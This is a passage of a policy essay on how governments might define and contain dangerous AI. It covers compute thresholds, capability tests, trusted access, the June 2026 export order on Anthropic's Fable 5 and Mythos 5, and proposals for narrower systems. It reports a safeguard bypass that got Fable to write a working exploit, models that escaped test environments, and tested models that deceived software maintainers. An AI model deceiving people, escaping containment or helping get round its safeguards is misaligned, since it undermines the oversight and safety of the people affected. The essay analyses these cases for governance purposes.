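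In their list of harms, Gupta and Reddie limit psychological harm to things like propaganda and deepfakes on a scale designed to incite violence, disrupt civic life or imitate official messages. Yet any model that writes fluently can produce such propaganda, so nearly every chatbot might meet the capability half of the definition.

They say the clause about decisive advantage narrows the definition to what could plausibly change the outcome of a war. But it widens the definition, because a system qualifies if it can either cause harm or give a decisive advantage. One of their examples is planning military logistics, which general models can also help with. The last clause covers any system that materially reduces the skill, time or resources an attacker needs. A translation program does that for a fraudster. The word "materially" is also as vague as "meaningful" and "significantly" in companies'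 own thresholds.

Gupta and Reddie would settle such questions with continually updated tests that each specify the data, the measure of success, the working conditions and the hardware. They want to test what a system can do, because a model may answer detailed questions about chemistry without being able to plan a synthesis that works. CAISI would design the tests, and a secure government facility would run them. The results would determine export rules and compute thresholds. The plan is practical, but it amounts to a set of capability thresholds with a longer list of harms. Intent matters mainly when someone does damage with a model too weak to reach any of those thresholds.

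### The case for regulating uses

A government could instead regulate what people do with models, not the models themselves. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, recommend this as the normal approach. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft legal documents. The first use raises concerns about discrimination, the second about suitability for children and the third about confidentiality. A rule for the model as a whole has to ignore these details and rely on technical properties such as size and compute. Rules for each use can draw on existing law and on officials who already know the field.

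Rules about uses are also harder to evade. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which can produce crops with similarly desirable traits. Those crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law covered. A rule about the safety of the crop would have applied to both.

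Use-based regulation mostly works after the event, though. If a bank uses AI to discriminate against borrowers, a court can order it to pay them and to change its system. No court can undo an engineered pandemic, and a threat of prison may not deter someone who is willing to start one. Wang and colleagues therefore allow rules about the technology itself as a last resort, where the aim is to make something impossible and not merely illegal. They set three conditions:

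- Regulating the use is demonstrably impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the damage it does.

An engineered pandemic easily meets the first condition, but ordinary fraud probably doesn't, since police and banks already deal with it. Whether a rule about models meets the third depends on how much danger the rule would remove, and open-weight models make that amount much smaller.

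A government can also act on other steps that lead to the harm before it turns to the model. In biology, an attacker has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence, the sequence into a living organism, and the organism into something they can spread. Officials can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories. Wang and colleagues warn that AI may weaken these barriers by letting people skip steps, finding routes that use uncontrolled materials, or making the work faster and cheaper. Hackers face far fewer such barriers and may live in a country whose police won't cooperate. Regulating uses is therefore least adequate for hacking, which is also the danger that has grown fastest.

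### Trusted access

A rule about users can apply before any harm occurs. Under trusted access, a company gives vetted users abilities it withholds from the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview, works this way. In June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a few Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work. By September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Mythos 5's successor was available to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

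The public gets the more heavily safeguarded Fable, and verified security professionals get something in between. OpenAI also has access tiers for security work, called Daybreak, and a GPT-6 Cyber model. Its release of GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern.

The company has to decide whom to trust with the model. It could reasonably favour organisations whose work protects many others, or those able to use the model well and keep their accounts secure, but these two tests can conflict. The maker of a widely used operating system passes both. A small hospital is vital to its patients but may have nobody who can run the model or fix the problems it finds, so it might benefit more if a trusted security company did the work for it.

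Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). Someone still has to check each issue, write a patch and persuade people to install it.

### The head start and Saxe's objection

The main argument for trusted access is that it lets defenders use a new ability before attackers can, so they can find and repair flaws first. This head start has to be long enough to find a flaw, write a patch and get it installed. Suppose attackers get an equally good model five months after defenders do. A defender finds a flaw in the first month, the software's maker publishes a patch in the third, and a hospital installs it in the seventh. The hospital is exposed for two months, and the published patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

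Real head starts may be about this short. The AI Security Institute estimates that leading open models match the hacking skill of closed ones after 4 to 7 months. Commercial pressure also matters. Anthropic went from restricting Mythos Preview to selling a public model of the same class in less than three months, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), though the public model had safeguards.

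In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026), who writes about AI and security, argues that restriction leaves defenders worse off. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because a skilled, well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it likes by traditional means.

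Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid closed models, because the companies that run them watch for misuse and block it. Attackers can instead take an open model that is a few months behind, remove its safeguards and train it further for hacking. Blocking security work on closed models would then mostly hurt defenders. Saxe wants companies to make the strongest abilities widely available on closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

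This is a strong argument against making ordinary security teams wait for approval, but it is weaker on who the attackers are. If elite teams can already get in anywhere, the danger from AI is that many more people will be able to do what those teams do, and some of them will use whatever is most convenient. Defenders also may not move faster, because many organisations fail to install patches that already exist, and Saxe's list of security problems includes old software with known flaws.

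Saxe also points out that attackers have so far used AI mostly to improve existing tactics, with no sudden crisis. In July 2026, that was fair evidence about the models attackers had. But almost nobody could use Mythos without safeguards, so it was weak evidence about what would have happened if everyone could.

Saxe goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He argues that businesses may otherwise run Chinese models on their servers, and that a hidden weakness in those models could do more damage than attackers with better tools. But his proposal for closed models depends on a company monitoring users and cutting them off, which no company can do with open models.

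### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government drew a line between users itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. (Andrew Reddie is also one of the two authors of the definition of weaponisation.)

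On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

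In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the bypass was essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic confirmed that Fable had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. It then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight reproduced the exploit.

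Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for other researchers to check. The government may also have had another reason to act. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymously sourced reports that officials feared a China-linked group might gain access to Mythos.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days the listed organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5, which had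 more safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, help write standards for future models and give officials early access to its most capable ones. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal powers.

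### What the order controlled

The order could have applied to the weights, the service, the nationality of users or two named products. The weights are the least likely target because customers never receive them. The withdrawn diffusion rule had covered exports of weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

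In practice, the order controlled a service. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

Nationality determined who could use the service, but it was a poor guide to danger. An American criminal in Ohio was allowed to use it, while a Canadian who worked on safety at Anthropic was not. A list of trusted organisations, as in the second letter, is a much better test.

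Finally, the order applied to two products by name. This rule is easy to apply, since anyone can tell whether a product is called Fable 5. But nobody can tell from a name whether the next model will need a licence, or why eight other models that could write the same exploit didn't need one.

The other ways of defining the target would have given different answers.

| Definition | What it would have implied for Fable 5 in June 2026 |
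|---|---|
| Computing power | The bypass changes nothing, and Mythos 5 gets the same treatment, because they share one underlying model |
| Measured capability | Restrict it if the test is what the model can do without safeguards, but not if the test is what the bypass added to other available tools |
| Dangerous knowledge | Repair the filter that let the request through |
| Purpose | Allow people to find and fix flaws, and prosecute anyone who uses them to break in |
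| User | Give Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and Fable 5 to the public |

The settlement combined a repaired filter for Fable with a list of approved users for Mythos, which was close to what Anthropic had been doing before the order.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a choice that corresponds to the two answers for measured capability. A government can restrict only models that add to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach. Hoefer points out, in favour of the second approach, that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The second approach is also easier for officials, who would not need to know what every other model can do. But it could cover nearly every leading model, and eight models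 with the same ability were already in use. Anthropic had the better case for this bypass.

### Who can see the user

Purpose is the most specific target, because a rule against preparing attacks places no burden on an honest virologist. It is also stable, as the Novichok case shows. But harm can occur without a harmful purpose. In July 2026, models being tested in Britain deceived software maintainers, which none of the testers had intended. Purpose also does badly on scarcity, since anyone can form a bad intention.

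Trusted accounts are scarce because the company limits how many it issues. Attackers may steal one or bribe an employee who has one, and they do not need one if another model can do the same job. The way the company chooses its users determines how specific the target is. Vetting by employer and type of work is far better than vetting by nationality, but it can exclude a student or a volunteer who maintains important software at home. Even if the company keeps the same principle for years, it has to review the list of users constantly as people change jobs and organisations suffer break-ins.

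Targeting a purpose or a user requires someone who can observe them. A user's purpose shows, if at all, in the pattern of their requests, and their identity shows when they open an account. A company that hosts a model can check both and refuse service, but its customers lose some privacy. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get past the safeguards. These checks also give private companies a good deal of power. Reddie worries that the companies are becoming gatekeepers for a strategically important technology while their commercial incentives may conflict with the public interest.

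People can use open-weight models without anyone checking who they are or what they want them for. Once someone has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, Moonshot can neither see what they ask it nor refuse to answer. A cloud company that rents out chips might still ask its customers who they are, but nobody asks people who have their own hardware. Making a chemical weapon, by contrast, usually requires buying ingredients from a supplier, who can ask what they are for. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain a model once it is published.

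## Combining definitions, or building narrower systems

Compute, capability, knowledge, purpose and user all fall short as control targets, but in different ways. Operations are easy to count, but the count can't single out a model that writes exploits. A hacking test can, but it is impractical to run on every new model. Containment doesn't need a single target, so these five shouldn't all be rejected just because none is good enough alone.

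Older weapons-control regimes combine several definitions of what they control. Exporting states control centrifuge parts as well as uranium, and the Chemical Weapons Convention defines weapons by purpose but uses lists and quantities to decide which plants to inspect. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, thinks calls for comprehensive AI regulation confuse the use of AI within a country with the worldwide development of ever more capable systems. Governments can broadly regulate use, but the usual methods are weaker for development, partly because compliance is so hard to verify. If Koonin is right, a government needs at least one target for each.

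### A layered scheme

The most common combination has three layers. A compute threshold selects models for testing, officials or companies use the test results to choose safeguards, and the safeguards vary by user. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute to decide which models to test. They would also let precautionary safeguards start at the threshold, provided a company could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The third layer already exists at Anthropic and OpenAI, which use access tiers to give different users different levels of access.

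*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* combines compute and tests differently. It proposes limiting the compute used in training runs, because tests can't find a danger that nobody has thought of. Tests would be used to decide when to adjust the limit. For example, if a new model matched the previous best model's performance with a quarter of the compute, officials would know the limit had become too high. The proposal would use broad tests of ability and add a large safety margin because tests are imprecise.

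Applying filters in sequence saves work, but each filter can miss dangerous models, and the misses add up. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 50 for testing, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Testers recognise 7 of those 8 and wrongly flag 2 harmless models. The regulator has run 50 tests instead of 1,000 and restricted only two harmless models. But three dangerous models are still unrestricted, because the threshold excluded two and the testers missed one.

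Better tests would not catch the two models that nobody tested. To catch them, the regulator needs another criterion for deciding which models to test, such as whether a model was trained on virus genomes, whatever its size. Each added criterion brings in more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones.

### Four models in the scheme

The first example is a general model trained with 10²⁶ operations and sold as a hosted service. Every layer of the scheme applies to it. The model crosses the compute threshold, testers find that it can write exploits, and the company restricts that ability to vetted users. The scheme can still fail if testers miss something, a user gets past the safeguards or a thief copies the weights.

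A university laboratory then publishes a protein design model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. By the formula *C* = 6*ND*, training took 1.8 × 10²² operations, less than a five-hundredth of the EU's main threshold. That is also below the special threshold for biological models in Order 14110. No test is required, and anyone can use the weights without opening an account. A rule about training data could cover the model. Without such a rule, the remaining barriers are the laboratory work and the screening of DNA orders.

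A distilled model is harder to cover. Suppose a start-up trains a small general model on the answers of a much stronger one and publishes the weights. The training run is far below the threshold unless the regulator also counts the stronger model's compute, and no company can see who uses the small model. The stronger model's owner may notice an account that sends millions of varied questions, but only if the model is hosted rather than open-weight. A hacker who downloads the small model doesn't need a laboratory either, so none of the layers covers this case. For now, the small model will usually be worse than the stronger one at long attacks, which limits the damage.

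Finally, a developer might train its largest model yet and use it only for its own research. The training run would cross any compute threshold, and testers could examine the model if the law gave them access before release. However, the EU's duties mainly concern models that companies place on the market. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, but the state can't use this requirement to block that use. Access tiers don't help much when the users are the company's own engineers and AI agents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites recent incidents in which such models escaped their test environments, and considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate the risks.

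| Case | Compute threshold | Capability tests | Safeguards by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hosted model | Catches it | Show which abilities to restrict | Work while the company keeps the weights |
| Small biological design model | Misses it | Not due, unless training data is also a trigger | None |
| Open-weight model distilled from a stronger one | Misses it, unless the stronger model's compute counts | Not due | None, except on a hosted teacher |
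| Unreleased internal model | Catches it, if the law covers training | Possible, if testers get access | Depend on the company restricting itself |

### Regulating the developer

A law that regulates models also has to define where one model ends and the next begins, even though developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating the company instead. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

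Their comparison is with banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time, since what the maker does next rarely makes a medicine riskier once it has left the factory.

Supervising a whole AI company would cover dangers that no test of a model can find. The company might guard an important algorithm badly, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish one of its own safety procedures. Two models that are fairly safe separately can also be dangerous when used together, for example if a highly capable agent has no secret information about pathogens but a much weaker model does.

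A spending trigger also gives companies less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If finding one brings new legal duties, a company has a reason not to look. A company that meets the spending threshold is covered whatever it finds, and the law could require it to report regularly what it found and how it searched. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but courts and regulators have long experience treating such groups as one firm.

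The sample law still depends on generality, because it counts only research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to typical human cognition or better. Schuett's objection to definitions that rely on human intelligence applies here too. This matters little for OpenAI or Google, which are clearly doing such research, but it could matter a great deal for a company that claims to build only specialised systems.

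Of the four cases, this approach covers the hosted model and is the best option for the unreleased one. It misses the university laboratory and the start-up, which spend far too little to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict rules on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states.

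The US government is considering a version of the idea. According to Lawfare, an organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates itself. Membership would determine who has to follow the rules, but not what level of safety is enough. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, objects that no American law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

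### Suleyman's proposal for narrower systems

All these schemes take general models as given, but in November 2025 Suleyman proposed building narrower systems instead. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and says nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee its safety. His alternative, humanist superintelligence, consists of systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He argues that a series of focused systems poses less severe containment problems. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Project Syndicate, Suleyman (2025) is firmer, saying that developers *must* focus on domain-specific superintelligence.

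Narrower systems would make containment easier to target, which is a strong argument for building them. If one system handled biology and another handled contracts, a government could contain the biology system without restricting lawyers' use of the other. Someone who stole the contract system would get no help making a virus.

But narrow systems can be dangerous within their field. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they changed a drug-design program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it sought them out. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Dividing AI by subject would separate chemistry from law, but the same chemistry program could still be used to design both medicines and poisons.

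"Domain-specific" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a model trained to know only one field or a general model sold as a product for one field. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20%, though they worked without books or colleagues. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs general language models through the steps of a diagnosis, and it got its best score using OpenAI's o3. The product is narrow, but the model inside it can also write software and discuss poisons, and anyone who took the weights would have all of those abilities.

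His list of promising domains raises the same doubt. Two of them, medicine and clean energy, are recognisable fields. The third is an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it is hard to think of a task this excludes.

### Why general models keep winning

Cost is one reason companies build general models rather than specialised ones. Suppose a general model costs $500 million to train and a specialised one costs $100 million. A company that wants to serve 20 fields would spend $2 billion on specialised models, four times as much, and would then have 20 models to maintain. Customers' work also spans several fields. A hospital may want one system to read a scan report, check a drug interaction, write to the patient and fix the billing software.

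The technical reason is that fields share skills. A medical model has to read untidy notes, reason about probabilities and follow instructions, and training on other subjects improves all three. Microsoft's own researchers found evidence of this in 2023, when Harsha Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4, a general model, with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted to medicine. With careful prompting and no extra training, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

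Specialised models do well where the data look nothing like ordinary text and the task is easy to state. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is the best-known example. Even there, their advantage may not last, since Anthropic's general models have already beaten specialised protein models on the virus-shell task.

Suleyman acknowledges that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that only coordination among companies and governments can solve this problem. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. A company that does this has to accept losing some customers to rivals that put capability first.

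Microsoft's history offers a little evidence of how attractive a limit is to the company under it. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) explains that Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence and capped the training compute of its models. Suleyman called this private compute threshold a big limitation. After a new contract removed it, he told Axios that Microsoft would build safer "frontier models" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025).

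### Microsoft's models and the statements of autumn 2026

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* appears on a website that also advertises the company's models. Three of them fit the proposal reasonably well, because one transcribes speech, one generates speech and one makes images. MAI-Thinking-1 does not fit it, since Microsoft sells the model for "the complex problems that matter most" and advertises its results in both reasoning and programming.

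MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, which helps engineers write software, is the most awkward case. It is domain-specific by any ordinary standard, yet hacking ability at Anthropic grew out of programming. Suleyman himself made a related point in a September 2026 interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*: "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems." A model limited to programming can therefore still be put to a very broad range of uses.

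The draft code, published on 14 September, mostly concerns behaviour. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the code requires Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) adds that a model may not widen its own goals, and that any AI agent it delegates work to must obey the same limits. The code puts predictable control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

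These rules suit general models as well as narrow ones. They address the danger that an AI system escapes its operators' control, but do less to stop a person from misusing a system that follows instructions. Limits on autonomy also do less about misuse, because someone planning a poisoning may need only one answer from the system.

To prevent misuse, Microsoft's code bans exploits, intrusion procedures, target planning and ways to evade detection, and neither users nor operators can override the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI make exceptions for vetted defenders. If Microsoft makes none, its rule will be simpler to enforce but will turn away penetration testers. Microsoft also sorts its models by ability. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it tracks a set of high-risk capabilities and studies who might use each one and how much harm could follow. A company whose models each stayed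 within a safe domain would have less need for these assessments.

Suleyman's other statements that autumn were about control and coordination. He wanted laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties, though he told Herrera that the laboratories still had to find a neutral evaluator and agree on what the evaluator's work would involve. He also argued that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). On 30 November he told Axios that companies should not build anything they cannot align, meaning anything they cannot get to serve human interests reliably (The News International, 2026, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*).

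Microsoft also sells AI. In September its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that superintelligence must stay under human control and called for broader access to AI (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). A company can pursue both aims with a well-monitored service, but broad access makes it harder to stop a technology from spreading, as containment in Suleyman's original sense sometimes requires.

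Microsoft has not yet shown that narrow systems can replace general ones. Its proposal is better evidence that a company can sell narrow products. That is still useful, because most users of a diagnostic tool have no reason to ask it for an exploit, and the company can block the few who do.

### Defending society instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that the model is the right place to prevent misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they consider a request for a persuasive email. The same text may be marketing or phishing, depending on who sends it, to whom, and with what link. The model lacks this information, but an email provider or web browser has much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse mostly belong in systems like these, and liken trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to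 build a computer that nobody can misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that trying to stop powerful AI from spreading makes society fragile, because it requires the cooperation of everyone able to build it, and their number keeps growing as costs fall. A country that relied on keeping a hacking model secret would neglect its defences, and a leak would leave it worse off than a country that had never tried. They prefer resilience, the ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, a hospital with tested backups can survive ransomware whether a person or a model wrote it.

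Resilience is the only one of these approaches that addresses the distilled open-weight model, and it needs no definition of dangerous AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly think that if dangerous abilities have spread widely, massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be amply justified. They expect defenders to use the most advanced models for this, so the companies that build those models would still need supervision.

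Some harms may spread faster than people can respond. The first Covid-19 vaccine took nearly 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and an international coalition now aims for 100 days. Suppose an engineered virus has infected 100 people when that clock starts, and infections double every five days. After 100 days they have doubled 20 times:

100 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 million

Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour, and defenders can make this happen sooner. If masks, ventilation and early warning stretched the doubling time to ten days, the total would be 100 × 2¹⁰, or about 100,000. Such resilience can cut the total a thousandfold, but only if someone has bought the masks and fitted the ventilation beforehand. A software patch can take days instead of months, which helps defenders, but a software attack can reach thousands of networks in an hour.

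The disagreement is partly about speed. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people were adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. If so, defenders have less time to adapt. Since then, hacking models have improved faster than many organisations install patches, which supports the reply, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view is supported by the fact that most of the feared damage has not happened. In a joint article in November 2025, the two groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, that audits and reporting would help, and that governments should watch for a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research inside a company. This last risk is another that involves an unreleased model, and better email filters would not reduce it.

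Containment and resilience also depend on each other more than this debate suggests. Delaying the spread of an ability helps little unless defenders use the time, and they need that time to install ventilation or replace old software. Even unreliable containment of the model is worth having against a pandemic, because society can't learn from repeated small failures there as it can with fraud.

### How generality can help control

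General models are hard to contain partly because so many people want them. But the economics that favour one large model over 20 small ones also leave a few companies serving most of the market, and those companies can see patterns that a maker of specialised software could not. For example, a company whose model is used for both programming and correspondence might notice one customer probing a business's servers in the morning and drafting false invoices to its accountants in the afternoon. If the customer used a separate narrow service for each task, each provider would see only one of the two activities.

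A fix to one widely used model also reaches all its users quickly. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass that Amazon had found in Fable 5, it protected every Fable customer at once. If people instead used thousands of specialised models, many small enough to train unnoticed, a regulator would have to find each owner and persuade them to act. Suleyman's proposal could therefore make individual systems easier to restrict but harder to monitor collectively.

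The same concentration creates new dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a system used by hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies, where one successful attack on it could disrupt services across the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard dependence on a few models as a weakness. If Saxe is right, serious attackers will avoid the monitored services anyway.

The concentration is not guaranteed either. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes it to a period when better models required ever larger pre-training runs, which let regulators track the leading developers through their chips and electricity. The paper warns that these conditions may end if developers find other routes to capability. If long reasoning at the time of use matters more, companies with many chips will keep an advantage for the largest jobs, but a much smaller one for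 a single break-in that takes little computing.
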